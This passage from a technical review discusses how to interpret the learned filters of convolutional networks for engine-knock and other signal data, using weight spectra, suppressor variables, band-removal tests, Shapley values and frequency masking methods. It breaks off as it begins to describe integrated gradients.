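Researchers often add zeros to the end of the weights before the FFT, which is called zero-padding. With 589 zeros after 11 weights, the entries are 150 Hz apart and the plot becomes a smooth curve. The padding fills in $H(f)$ between the original entries, so the plot shows the peak's location more accurately. For the straight-line kernel, the plotted peak moves from 8.2 to about 5.5 kHz. Padding doesn't make the curve's bumps narrower, because the curve still comes from the same 11 weights.

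For instance, suppose an 11-sample kernel is the sum of two cosines at 3.9 and 6.5 kHz, both centred on its middle sample. The padded spectrum has one broad bump, highest at zero frequency, instead of two peaks. If the cosines are replaced with sines, the bump moves to about 5.8 kHz, where neither component lies. So the spectrum would not reveal the two modes even if the kernel contained both, and a peak at 5.8 kHz would not show that the network had learned a resonance at that frequency.

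### Several layers that act as one filter

Longer kernels and stacks of layers can resolve much more. Bacsa, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Convolutional Neural Networks as Finite Impulse Response Filters*, examined networks in which the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, follows each convolutional layer. For inputs near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so each layer is nearly linear. Two linear convolutions in a row are equivalent to a single longer one. For example, a filter (1, 1) that adds neighbours, followed by a filter (1, −1) that takes a difference, has the same effect as the single filter (1, 0, −1). A whole stack of $M$ layers collapses in this way into

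$$W = w^{1} * w^{2} * \dots * w^{M},$$

where $*$ stands for convolution. If each kernel has $p$ weights, the combined filter has $M(p-1)+1$.

The group tested this on a task with a known answer. They passed white noise, which contains all frequencies equally, through a conventional filter that keeps a 1 Hz band around 10, 23 or 36 Hz. Then they trained networks to turn the raw noise into the filtered version, using 9,000 pairs sampled at 100 Hz. A three-layer network isolated the target band, but a single-layer network failed. For the detailed comparison at the three frequencies, they used five to seven layers with kernels of 75 or 87 weights. The collapsed filters closely resembled textbook designs for the same bands, apart from differences in gain. Penalizing asymmetric filters during training probably helped, since the textbook filters are symmetric.

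Bacsa and colleagues cite theoretical results on complexity to explain why the single layer fails, and estimate that it would need several orders of magnitude more weights. Low frequency resolution is probably part of the reason. One kernel of 75 weights at 100 Hz resolves about 1.3 Hz, which is wider than the target band. Five such layers combine into a filter of 371 weights, which resolves about 0.3 Hz.

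They also warn against short kernels and recommend more than 35 weights. Most published convolutional networks use fewer than 10 weights per kernel, a habit the group traces to image processing. Such kernels tend to act as low-pass or high-pass filters, which keep everything below or above some frequency, and cannot single out a narrow band. The number of periods of the target that a kernel holds also matters. A kernel of 75 weights at 100 Hz holds 7.5 periods of a 10 Hz tone, while the knock kernels hold one period of their targets by design.

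The group then studied mechanical vibration. They describe one test as a simulated beam, though the model is a row of masses connected by springs. In the simpler version, the network received the random force that shook two masses and had to predict their accelerations. The learned filters had peaks at both natural frequencies, but each filter mixed the two. In another version, the network received only the accelerations, which it had to compress and then reconstruct, and its filters separated the two modes. With nine masses, only the lowest four modes appeared reliably, and several of the others were already weak in the simulated motion.

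The last test used recordings from the Z24 bridge in Switzerland, which engineers shook and measured before its demolition in 1998. Earlier measurements had found ten natural frequencies between 3.87 and 26.6 Hz. The group trained a network with eight layers and 201-weight kernels on 50-second stretches of vibration. The summed spectra of its filters recovered natural frequencies of the bridge, and their peaks were more prominent than those from a standard method that used the full 28 minutes of data. Some peaks were slightly off in frequency, and the higher modes were hard to see even in the recordings themselves.

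These results show that learned filters can reveal a structure's resonances when the kernels are long and the layers are nearly linear. The task also matters, because a network that reconstructs a vibration must output a signal with the right spectrum, and its filters therefore need peaks at the natural frequencies. A knock detector only has to output a number between 0 and 1, so its filters don't need to match a resonance.

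### Why the knock network does not reduce to one filter

In the knock network, ReLU sets negative values to zero, which creates frequencies that were not in the input. A 3.9 kHz tone with an amplitude of 1 becomes a constant of 0.32, a 3.9 kHz tone of amplitude 0.5, a 7.8 kHz tone of amplitude 0.21, and weaker tones at higher frequencies. A filter in the next layer that passes 7.8 kHz might therefore seem to match the first radial mode of a 145 mm engine when it is responding to the lowest mode.

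The effect of ReLU also depends on the rest of the signal. ReLU passes the ringing unchanged when the slow pressure hump keeps a filter's output above zero, and removes it when the hump keeps the output below zero. The same ringing can therefore have different effects at different times in one cycle, so no single curve $H(f)$ can describe the network.

The pooling steps aren't linear either, because which of two neighbouring values each step keeps depends on the signal. Each step also halves the sampling rate, so the third layer works at 22.5 kHz, and anything above 11.25 kHz appears there as a lower frequency.

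These steps can also give the network abilities that its first layer lacks. In Model d, each value after the third pooling step depends on about 125 pressure samples, or 1.4 milliseconds. A linear filter of that length would have a resolution of about 0.7 kHz, just enough to tell all five modes of a 145 mm engine apart. The whole network may therefore distinguish resonances that its 11-sample kernels cannot, and the spectra of the first-layer weights would not show this ability.

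Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball (2017), in *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks*, found that later layers can respond to a frequency's amplitude but not its phase, which a linear filter cannot do. They studied networks that use scalp recordings of brain signals to recognise whether a person is moving the left hand, the right hand or both feet, or is resting. They shifted the phase of one frequency at a time, which moves its peaks and troughs without changing their height, and measured how much each layer's activations changed. The earliest layer they examined was sensitive to phase. This sensitivity vanished in the second layer for 50 to 100 Hz, in the third for 13 to 30 Hz and in the fourth for 7 to 13 Hz. In the same layers, sensitivity to the amplitude of these frequencies levelled off at its highest value.

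When the peaks of an input tone move, the peaks of a linear filter's output always move too. These networks seem to convert each frequency band into a measure of its strength, much like an envelope. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that the weights of later layers are hard to interpret because they act on the outputs of earlier layers rather than on the signal.

### Networks whose weights reveal more

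For some very simple networks, the weights settle what the network has learned. Agyei-Baah, Rahman and Smith (2026), in *An Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Fluid Dynamics*, trained a single kernel of three weights to predict how the velocity of a fluid between two walls changes from one moment to the next. Their training data came from the standard numerical formula

$$u_i^{t+1} = u_i^t + C\,(u_{i+1}^t - 2u_i^t + u_{i-1}^t),$$

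where $u_i^t$ is the velocity at grid point $i$ and time step $t$, and the constant $C$ is 0.045125. After subtracting the old velocity and dividing by $C$, the correct weights are (1, −2, 1), which is the example kernel (−1, 2, −1) with its signs reversed.

The network learned 1.00003, −1.99997 and 1.00003, and five runs from different random starting weights all converged on the correct values. The group reports errors of around $10^{-8}$, but the weights they print are off by about $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ before the division by $C$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ after it, which is still very close. The comparison is convincing because the network has no other layers that could change the meaning of the weights, and the formula behind the data specifies exactly what they should be.

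The same network failed on another flow, which had zero velocity at both walls and a sine wave as its starting profile. Four runs gave four different sets of weights, including (0.14, −0.38, 0.15) and (−0.04, −0.03, −0.04). Agyei-Baah and colleagues explain that a flow that only decays does not determine a unique set of weights.

The data, a decaying sine wave, contain only one spatial frequency. On this grid, the two neighbours of any point add up to 1.89 times the value at that point. To predict the decay, the middle weight plus 0.946 times the sum of the outer weights has to be about −0.11. All four sets of published weights give between −0.10 and −0.11. Each run learned nearly the right frequency response at the one frequency in the data and the wrong response at other frequencies.

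Training can only determine a filter's response at frequencies that the data contain. In an engine's pressure trace, most of the energy is at low frequencies. At frequencies where the signal is weak, the shape of a learned filter may come more from the random starting weights than from the engine, so a bump there is poor evidence of learning.

An ultrasound study is an intermediate case between the fluid network and the knock network. Tissue weakens the ultrasound passing through it, and weakens high frequencies more. In *Estimating the Ultrasound Attenuation Coefficient Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jarosik, Byra and colleagues (2022) simulated echoes of a 5 MHz pulse from tissue with different degrees of attenuation. They then trained a small network to tell the weakest attenuation from the strongest. The network had one convolutional layer, an averaging step and one fully connected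 layer.

Several of the learned filters looked like band-pass filters, with mean frequencies between 0 and 10 MHz and most close to 5 MHz. This agrees with the physics but is unsurprising, because the pulse puts most of the signal's energy there. The output weights are more interesting. Ten filters had mean frequencies around 7 MHz, and the output for strong attenuation gave their signals negative weights near the end of the window, where the echoes come from deeper tissue. High frequencies at that depth therefore lower the output for strong attenuation, as the physics predicts.

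Because only one layer follows the filters, Jarosik and colleagues could read the direction of a filter's effect as well as its frequency. This is stronger evidence than a match between peaks, but it comes from simulated signals, and the group did not test it by altering the 7 MHz content. In the knock network, more than 600,000 weights separate the filters from the output, so nobody can trace a filter's effect by eye.

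### Weights that cancel noise

Even in a completely linear model, a large weight doesn't mean that an input contains the signal of interest. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate this with two sensors. One records a brain signal $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance:

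$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best way to recover the signal is to subtract: $x_1 - x_2 = s$. The weights are (1, −1), equal in size, although $x_2$ contains none of the signal. Someone who read the weights as showing where the signal is would wrongly conclude that both sensors record it. According to Haufe and colleagues, the two nonzero weights imply only that at least one of the sensors records the signal.

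Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct for that rise.

The weight on the uninformative input $x_2$ can be much larger than the weight on $x_1$. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) works out the general case, where the disturbance reaches the two inputs with different strengths. If $x_2$ picks up only a tenth of the disturbance in $x_1$, the best weights are (1, −10). In practice, $x_2$ also has its own noise, which limits the effect. If $x_2$ records the full disturbance plus independent noise, its best weight shrinks from −1 to $-\sigma_d^2/(\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2)$, where $\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances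 of the disturbance and the extra noise. Suppressors therefore matter most when the inputs share strong disturbances.

The inputs can be time periods instead of separate sensors. Haufe and colleagues describe a classifier that compares brain activity before and after a stimulus. It may give large weights to both periods, even though the activity before the stimulus contains no information about the response. The same can happen with the samples inside a kernel or with frequency bands.

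Suppose that knock strengthens the oscillation near 3.9 kHz, and that normal combustion excites both that mode and the one near 8.1 kHz by varying amounts. This is plausible, since Ofner and colleagues mention that resonances from regular combustion can set off false alarms in the standard MAPO method. A network could then subtract the strength at 8.1 kHz from the strength at 3.9 kHz to isolate the part due to knock. Its 8.1 kHz filter would match a calculated mode and the network's output would depend on it, yet ringing at 8.1 kHz would not be a sign of knock. Conversely, a filter at 30 kHz, far from the calculated modes, might help detect knock by measuring background noise that the network subtracts from the ringing.

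For linear models, there is a way to convert weights into a map of where the signal is. Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance of the inputs, which records how strongly the inputs vary and how much they vary together. For a single output, up to a scaling factor,

$$a = \Sigma_x w.$$

If $s$ has a variance of 1 and $d$ an independent variance of 9, then $x_1$ has a variance of 10, $x_2$ has a variance of 9, and their covariance is also 9. The calculation for the two sensors gives

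$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which correctly assigns the signal to $x_1$ alone.

The same calculation works for a single first-layer filter of the knock network. A researcher would collect many 11-sample stretches of pressure, compute their covariance and multiply it by the kernel. The result shows the pressure pattern that accompanies a high filter output in real cycles. If the filter mostly responds to the hump, the pattern will be nearly flat, even if the frequency response of the weights peaks at a resonance. The pattern doesn't show whether later layers use the filter to detect knock or to cancel something else.

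Non-linear networks need a different approach because the best weights change from one input to the next. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) approximates the network with a linear model around one input at a time and applies the covariance correction there. The paper tests this on a toy problem with two informative inputs and a suppressor, where the label depends on the product of two hidden signals. Three common methods gave the suppressor substantial importance, while the corrected version reduced it almost to zero. The method needs enough training examples close to the input in question and a way to describe each input with fewer numbers.

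## Removing or altering one frequency band at a time

The spectra of the first-layer weights don't show whether the knock network's output depends on the frequencies its filters pass. To find out, a researcher can change the strength of one frequency band in the input, leave the other bands alone and measure how much the output changes. The change in output is the network's band sensitivity. It reflects every layer, not just the first, and because it comes from an intervention, it can be evidence that the network relies on that band. But the test can miss reliance on bands that carry the same information, and careless filtering produces signals unlike any in the network's training data.

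### The test step by step

1. Compute the discrete Fourier transform (DFT) of a signal, which gives the entries $X_k$.
2. Multiply the entries in the chosen band $B$ by a factor $g$. A factor of 0 removes the band, 0.5 halves its amplitude and 1.1 raises it by 10%. A positive factor keeps the phase, so the peaks and troughs of each frequency component stay where they were.
3. Transform the result back into a signal.
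4. Run the trained network on the original and the altered signal and record the difference between the outputs.
5. Repeat this for many signals and average the differences.

In symbols, the altered signal is

$$x^{B}_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} G_k X_k\, e^{2\pi i k n/N}, \qquad G_k = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } k \in B \text{ or } N-k \in B,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and for a network $f$ and $M$ signals $x_1, \dots, x_M$, the band sensitivity is

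$$S_B = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left| f(x_i^{B}) - f(x_i) \right|.$$

The DFT of a real signal contains every frequency twice, at $k$ and at $N-k$, so both copies need the same factor. Taking the absolute value stops increases and decreases from cancelling out in the average. The signed average shows the direction of the effect, so reporting both is useful.

Ofner and colleagues did not run this test, so the numbers here only illustrate how it would work on their data. With DFT entries 150 Hz apart, the range of about 3.3 to 4.1 kHz for the lowest mode of a 145 mm engine corresponds to entries 22 to 27 and their copies, 573 to 578. Setting $g = 0.5$ reduces a steady 1 bar ripple at 3,900 Hz to 0.5 bar. If the network's output then drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the sensitivity for this cycle is 0.5. Ten adjacent bands of six entries each cover the range of the calculated modes, and their sensitivities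 form a profile. Each bore needs its own profile because the lowest mode of the 190 mm engine lies in a different band.

Much narrower bands would miss part of the ringing. An oscillation that dies away with a time constant of 1 millisecond has a spectral peak about 300 Hz wide, and cooling shifts the lowest mode by another 410 Hz, so a single 150 Hz entry would contain only a fraction of the ringing.

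The measured effect of removing a band also depends on where the researcher reads the network's output. If the knock network's last step is the usual logistic function, a drop in the score that enters it from 8 to 5 changes the output by only 0.006, while a drop from 1 to −2 changes it by 0.61. Clear knocking cycles would then seem insensitive to every band. Reading the score instead of the final output avoids this problem.

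### Four ways to alter a band

Researchers have used several versions of step 2, and they answer different questions.

| Change to the signal | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the band | Whether the output needs the band | Misses bands that duplicate each other |
| Remove everything except the band | Whether the band is enough by itself | The input hardly resembles a real signal |
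| Change amplitudes slightly at random | How steeply the output responds to each frequency | Shows nothing about large changes |
| Replace the band with another signal's | Whether the difference between the two signals in this band matters | Depends on the other signal |

Removal and small random changes can rank the same bands in opposite orders. Suppose that the network's score is twice the amplitude at 3.9 kHz plus ten times the amplitude at 30 kHz, and that knocking cycles typically have amplitudes of 1 bar at 3.9 kHz and 0.01 bar at 30 kHz. Removing the 3.9 kHz band lowers the score by 2, while removing the 30 kHz band lowers it by 0.1. But adding 0.01 bar raises the score by 0.02 at 3.9 kHz and by 0.1 at 30 kHz. The network is more sensitive to 30 kHz per bar, but real cycles contain too little of that frequency for it to matter much. Removal is therefore the better guide to what drives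 the predictions on real cycles. Small random changes estimate a slope, which gradient-based attribution computes directly.

Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020), in *timeXplain*, describe both removal with a filter and replacement. To replace bands in a signal with spectrum $X$, they take a second signal with spectrum $R$ and build

$$Y_k = \begin{cases} X_k & \text{if } k = 0 \text{ or } k \text{ lies in a band to keep,}\\ R_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

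The entry at $k = 0$, which sets the signal's average value, always comes from the original. The replacement changes little if the donor resembles the original, so the group averages over ten donors from each class. Exchanging bands between knocking and normal cycles in this way can test whether the network relies on a given band.

### What the method found in brain signals

The version with random amplitude changes comes from research on electroencephalography (EEG), the scalp recordings also used by Hartmann and colleagues. In *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for brain mapping and decoding* (2018, first released in 2017), Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues trained networks to recognise the same four classes: left hand, right hand, both feet and rest. They recorded 20 people for about 1,000 trials each. Their deep network reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 91.2%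 for a standard method that uses the strength of preselected frequency bands.

As with engine knock, the researchers knew in advance which frequencies should matter, because earlier work had shown that movement changes the strength of the alpha (7–13 Hz), beta (13–31 Hz) and gamma (71–91 Hz) bands. When someone moves a hand, alpha activity weakens over the hand area on the opposite side of the brain, and gamma activity strengthens.

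Schirrmeister and colleagues first made a correlation map. They filtered the EEG to one band, computed the squared envelope and averaged it over the stretch of signal that feeds into a given unit of the network. They then correlated this average with the unit's output and subtracted the correlations found in an untrained network. In deeper layers, the map increasingly resembled a map of how band strength varies with movement. This is evidence that the network encodes band strength, but they judged it insufficient because another feature that varies with band strength could have caused the unit's output.

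They therefore added an intervention. They transformed every training trial into its spectrum, added random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 to the amplitudes, and kept the phases. After transforming the trials back, they recorded how much the score for each class changed. They did this 400 times and computed the correlation

$$r_{k,c} = \operatorname{corr}(\Delta a_k, \Delta y_c),$$

where $\Delta a_k$ is the change in amplitude at frequency $k$ and $\Delta y_c$ the change in the score for class $c$. A positive value means that a stronger oscillation at this frequency makes the network favour that class.

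When the group averaged the absolute correlations over classes and electrodes, the result peaked clearly in the alpha, beta and gamma bands. The standard method's accuracy, measured band by band, peaked at similar frequencies. The signs of the correlations also made sense, since stronger alpha and beta activity raised the score for rest and stronger gamma activity lowered it. These correlations are better evidence than the filter spectra in the knock study because they measure the effect on the whole network's output. A match in both frequency and sign is also less likely to happen by chance than a match in frequency alone.

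The researchers checked that the network could still classify the trials after they added noise. Accuracy on the altered trials stayed above 99.5% of its original value for every person. This doesn't guarantee that the altered trials look like real EEG, because the noise was independent at each electrode and frequency, while real brain activity rises and falls together across neighbouring electrodes.

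The group also warns against drawing conclusions about the brain from the maps. For movements of the right hand, the map shows a positive alpha correlation on the right side of the scalp. This means that the network's score for "right hand" goes up when someone raises the alpha amplitude at those electrodes and leaves everything else unchanged. It doesn't show that alpha activity there increases when people move their right hand. The network may be comparing the two sides of the scalp to cancel shared noise, like the suppressor variables that Haufe and colleagues described for linear models. If a knock network subtracts the strength at 8.1 kHz, the sign of the change in its output would help to reveal the subtraction.

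The test can also reveal almost nothing. In *The signature of robot action success in EEG signals*, Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2017) applied it to people watching videos of robots that either succeeded or failed at pouring a drink or lifting a ball. The frequency profiles were noisy, partly because band strength held little information about robot errors. A standard classifier based on band strength reached only 52% to 53% accuracy on the ball task, where guessing gives 50%. Using 30 rounds of random changes instead of 400 may have added to the noise. When the researchers altered the voltage at individual moments instead, they found clearer patterns. In the ball task, the network's sensitivity rose sharply about 4.75 seconds into the video, around when success or failure first became visible.

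A network with a flat frequency profile may still have learned to respond to the timing of an event, because timing depends on the phases, which the amplitude test leaves unchanged. For example, a knock network that used the moment of steepest pressure rise could also produce a flat profile.

### Bands that can stand in for each other

Knock often excites several resonance modes at once, and a network may need only one of them. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the strengths of two modes, and suppose that the network's output is

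$$f = \max(E_1, E_2).$$

In a cycle where both strengths are 1, the output is 1. If a researcher removes either mode, the output stays at 1 because the other remains. Both band sensitivities are therefore zero, although the network uses only these two modes. The output falls to zero only if the researcher removes both. Keeping only one mode makes that mode look important, because either one is enough to produce an output of 1.

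Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, offer a compromise. They average a band's contribution over every order in which the bands could enter the signal. If $v$ is the network's output with only the listed modes present, the value for the first mode is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1,2) - v(2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

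The second mode also gets a half. If its strength were 0.8 instead of 1, the values would be 0.6 and 0.4.

Shapley values credit both modes but don't show that they are redundant. Each mode also gets a value of one half in a network that computes $0.5E_1 + 0.5E_2$, but that network's output drops when either mode is removed. An engineer whose pressure sensor can't detect one of the modes needs to know which network is in use. Reporting the drops from removing each mode alone and both together distinguishes the two networks. The drops are 0, 0 and 1 for the maximum, and 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the average.

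The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of bands, because $d$ bands have $2^d$ combinations. Mujkanovic and colleagues use up to 30 bands, which would give about a billion combinations per signal, so they try 1,000 random ones and fit a linear model to the outputs to approximate the Shapley values. They warn that the result becomes noisy if there are too few samples for the number of bands. Using too few bands hides an important frequency in a wide band with unimportant ones.

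The knock study's five calculated modes have only 32 combinations. Ofner and colleagues report that their network classifies a cycle in less than a millisecond. Running all 32 combinations on all 2,880 cycles would therefore take about a minute and a half, not counting the filtering, so approximation is unnecessary.

### Random and learned masks

If nobody knows in advance which bands to test, random combinations can search the whole spectrum. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, multiply the spectrum by a mask $m$ of random zeros and ones and transform the result back:

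$$x^{m} = \mathrm{DFT}^{-1}\big(m \odot \mathrm{DFT}(x)\big).$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. After $K$ random masks, in which each entry survives with probability $p$, the relevance of frequency $k$ for class $c$ is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{Kp}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_c\big(x^{m_j}\big)\, m_{j,k}.$$

The relevance of frequency $k$ estimates the average output for the class when $k$ is present. In the example of two redundant modes, with $p = 0.5$, each mode has a relevance of 1. Every irrelevant frequency has a relevance of 0.75, because at least one of the two modes survives in three quarters of the masks. Random masks therefore detect both modes, which removing one frequency at a time would miss. Because irrelevant frequencies score above zero, the researcher has to look for values that stand out from the background.

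The group tested the method on artificial signals where the right answer was known. Each signal was a sum of sine waves, and its class depended on which of four frequencies it contained. Two networks, one trained with little noise and one with a lot, both classified every test signal correctly. With 3,000 masks per signal, FreqRISE ranked the correct frequencies at the top for both networks. Two methods that pass relevance backwards through the network found 99% of them for the low-noise network but only 52% and 64% for the high-noise network, even though both networks were equally accurate.

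Results on recorded speech were less clear-cut. Brüsch and colleagues removed the frequencies that each method ranked highest, from the top 5% to the top 50%, and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. For a network that recognises spoken digits, FreqRISE had an average score of 0.119, compared with 0.128 for the better of the two other methods (lower is better). For a network that recognises the speaker's gender, the scores were 0.226 and 0.232. In one example of a female voice, FreqRISE gave the most weight to the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal cords vibrate, which is known to differ between men and women.

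Random masking requires running the network many times (10,000 per recording in the speech experiments), and each mask removes about half of the spectrum. On a pressure trace, half of the masks would also remove the zero-frequency entry and with it the average pressure, which can be tens of bar. A sensible version for knock would always keep the lowest-frequency entries.

Another approach is to let an optimisation procedure find one good mask. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, split the signal into $L$ bands with a bank of filters $h_1, \dots, h_L$ and give each band a weight $m_l$ between 0 and 1:

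$$x^{m} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l\,(h_l * x).$$

The trained network stays fixed while gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise

$$-f_c(x)\log f_c(x^{m}) + \lambda \max\!\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l - r,\; 0\right).$$

The first term is small when the network still gives the masked signal a high probability for the class in question. The second penalises masks that keep more than a fraction $r$ of the bands, usually 5% to 15%. The group set $\lambda$ to 1. For a knock window split into 60 bands of 750 Hz, $r = 0.05$ would let a mask keep three bands without penalty. According to the paper, FLEXtime had the best average rank for faithfulness, robustness and smoothness across a range of datasets.

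A learned mask shows one set of bands that is enough to reproduce the prediction, but other sets may work just as well. For the network that outputs the maximum of two modes, a mask limited to one band would keep one mode and discard the other, and which one it keeps might depend on the mask's starting values. An engineer might then conclude that the discarded mode is irrelevant. Masks for normal cycles are even harder to interpret, because if the network outputs "normal" when the input is all zeros, a mask that removes every band also reproduces the prediction.

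Neither method, as described so far, shows when in the cycle a frequency matters. Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, learn a mask over a representation that records how the frequency content changes over time. For a transform $T$ with a way back, $T^{-1}$, the masked signal is

$$x^{m} = T^{-1}\big(m \odot T(x)\big).$$

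The new method keeps the two terms of the FLEXtime objective and adds two penalties. One discourages abrupt changes in the mask between neighbouring times or frequencies, and the other stops the mask from highlighting regions where the signal has almost no energy. In an artificial test, the label depended on a pair of telephone dialling tones in one of ten short time slots, with distracting tones in other slots. On average, 97% of the two highest-ranked entries were correct with the new method, compared with 93% for FreqRISE and 84% for a method that passes relevance backwards through the network.

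On recordings of speech and of sleeping people's brain activity, no method was best on every criterion. The sleep results also showed a problem with the usual way of scoring explanations, which adds parts of the signal in order of importance and rewards a fast rise in the probability of the correct class. With FreqRISE, the average probability rose to 0.95, although the network classifies only 80% of the complete signals correctly. Frehr and colleagues advise caution with such scores. The ranking probably favours parts that push the network towards the correct class and leaves out parts that push it towards other classes. A high score would then partly reflect how well the method steers the network, rather than how well it explains what the network does with a real signal.

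Time-frequency masks would suit knock because the ringing starts partway through the cycle, but their short time slots reduce the frequency resolution. In their experiments on real recordings, Frehr and colleagues use slots one twentieth as long as the signal. For a knock window, that would be 30 samples, which is the same length as Model a's kernels and too short to separate the modes.

### Retraining on one band answers a different question

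Researchers sometimes train a new network on each band and compare the accuracies. *Deep-Learning Approach for Tissue Classification using Acoustic Waves during Ablation* (Seppi and Cattin, 2024), a corrected version of an earlier paper, did this for a surgical laser that cuts bone. The aim was to identify the tissue from the sound of the tiny explosions each laser pulse causes, so that the laser can stop before it cuts the wrong tissue. The paper used 25,000 recordings from five types of pig tissue.

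A network given the spectrum from 0 to 1 MHz of five consecutive pulses reached 62.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 20%. Seppi and Cattin then trained the same design on one third of the spectrum at a time. Accuracy was 61.3% with the lowest third, 33.2% with the middle third and 36.1% with the highest third. A gradient-based attribution method also highlighted the low frequencies, and the researchers took the retraining results as confirmation.

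Retraining on separate bands shows which ones are informative, but not which ones the full network uses. The low band clearly contains nearly all the information that this design can extract from the spectrum. The full network is also unlikely to get its 62.2% from the middle or high band alone, because networks trained on those bands did much worse. But it might combine low and high frequencies, or the middle and high bands might do well together, which the researchers did not test. To find out which bands the full network uses, they would have to remove or alter bands in its input without retraining it.

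Accuracy by band also depends on the sensor. The microphone in this experiment worked between 0.1 and 0.8 MHz, so it was poorly suited to much of the highest third, and a different one might have made that band look more informative. Accuracy also varied between tissues, which the average doesn't show. The high-band network recognised 66% of the muscle recordings, more than the full network's 59%, but at most a third of the recordings of any other tissue, so it may have labelled too many recordings as muscle.

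The two approaches could easily give different results for knock. If knock excites both the first and the second circumferential mode, a network trained on either band might reach 90% accuracy, while a network trained on the complete signal might use only one of them. With retraining, each network is trained and tested on the same kind of filtered signal, so the inputs are never unfamiliar, but every band requires a new training run.

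### When filtering creates signals that no engine produces

When a band is removed, a network's output can change because the band is missing or because the altered signal is unlike anything in the training data. The second effect is a serious problem for the knock network because of the pressure hump. The DFT treats the 600 samples as one period of a repeating signal, so if the pressure ends 40 bar lower than it started, the repeated signal has a 40 bar jump where one period meets the next. A jump of size $D$ contributes a wave of amplitude about $D/(\pi k)$ at entry $k$, which is roughly 0.5 bar at 3,900 Hz. In the original trace, the contributions at all frequencies add up to a smooth curve. If a researcher sets entries 22 to 27 to zero in a normal cycle without ringing, the missing waves leave a ripple of up to about 3 bar near both ends of the window, which adds a sign of knock to a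 cycle that had none.

To fix this, the researcher can subtract a straight line through the first and last pressure values before the transform and add it back afterwards. For a smooth hump, this reduces the false ripple to well under 0.1 bar. The researcher can also filter a longer stretch of the recording and then extract the 600 samples, but this requires access to the full cycle.

Sharp band edges cause artefacts even without a jump. A filter that removes only a band 900 Hz wide spreads its effect over about 1.1 milliseconds on either side of an event. If knock starts suddenly, the filtered trace contains a faint oscillation before the start, which doesn't happen in a real cycle. Sharp edges also don't guarantee complete removal. A steady tone at 3,975 Hz lies halfway between two DFT entries and leaks into all the others, so about a tenth of its energy remains after entries 22 to 27 are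 deleted. In the *FLEXtime* paper, Brüsch and colleagues give such artefacts as a reason to use a bank of filters instead of deleting individual entries.

Softer filters reduce the ringing but blur the boundaries between bands. Mujkanovic and colleagues compare the sharp elliptic filter with a softer one designed by least squares. They recommend the softer filter for general use because the elliptic filter can become unstable, and reserve the elliptic filter for very narrow bands. With a softer filter, a researcher would probably have to test the modes at 8.1 and 8.9 kHz together as one band.

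Even a perfectly filtered signal may be unfamiliar to the network. Keeping only the band around 3.9 kHz removes the hump, so the pressure swings around zero and is negative half the time. The ReLU steps then act on the ringing in a way they never did during training. When testing whether a band is enough by itself, it is safer to also keep the slow part of the trace, for example everything below 2 kHz, although the test then measures what the band adds to the hump rather than what it can do alone.

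Small changes in amplitude, like those in the EEG study, keep the signal close to a real one, but they can't show what would happen if the ringing disappeared. Replacing a band with one from a real cycle gives it a realistic strength, but the combined signal may still be unrealistic, since the borrowed ringing can start at a different time from the pressure rise. In their review of earlier methods, Brüsch and colleagues describe another option, used by TimeX, of training a second network that handles masked inputs better. The explanation then applies to the second network, which may work differently from the original.

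Removing a band also changes more than the ringing, because a sudden pressure rise contains energy at all frequencies. If the pressure in a cycle jumps by 5 bar without any ringing, removing entries 22 to 27 still alters the trace by up to 0.4 bar around the jump. A network that measures the steepness of the rise would respond to this change, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it detects the resonance. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the reverse mistake, in which removing a spike from a signal also changes its spectrum, so a network that uses only frequencies seems to depend on the spike.

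Two comparisons help catch these errors. One is to remove the same band from normal cycles, which contain little ringing, so the output should barely change. The other is to remove a band of equal width that contains no calculated mode, such as one near 20 kHz. If the output changes as much in either comparison as it does when the 3.9 kHz band is removed from knocking cycles, the sensitivity is probably due to the filtering rather than the resonance.

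## Attributing predictions to the quantities engineers use

Removing a frequency band measures the effect of one change chosen by the researcher, whereas attribution methods divide a single prediction among all parts of the input, giving each part a score for its contribution. Many of these methods come from image recognition, where anyone can see whether the highlighted pixels belong to the right object. In a network that takes raw sensor signals, the parts are time samples, and a score for sample 312 of a pressure trace is hard to compare with a resonance at 3.9 kHz. Researchers therefore place a transform in front of the trained network so that the scores apply to frequencies or other quantities that theory can predict.

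### From time samples to frequencies

Integrated gradients is one of the most common attribution methods. It compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that lacks the information of interest. The method moves from the baseline to the input in small steps and averages how steeply the output responds to each part along the way:

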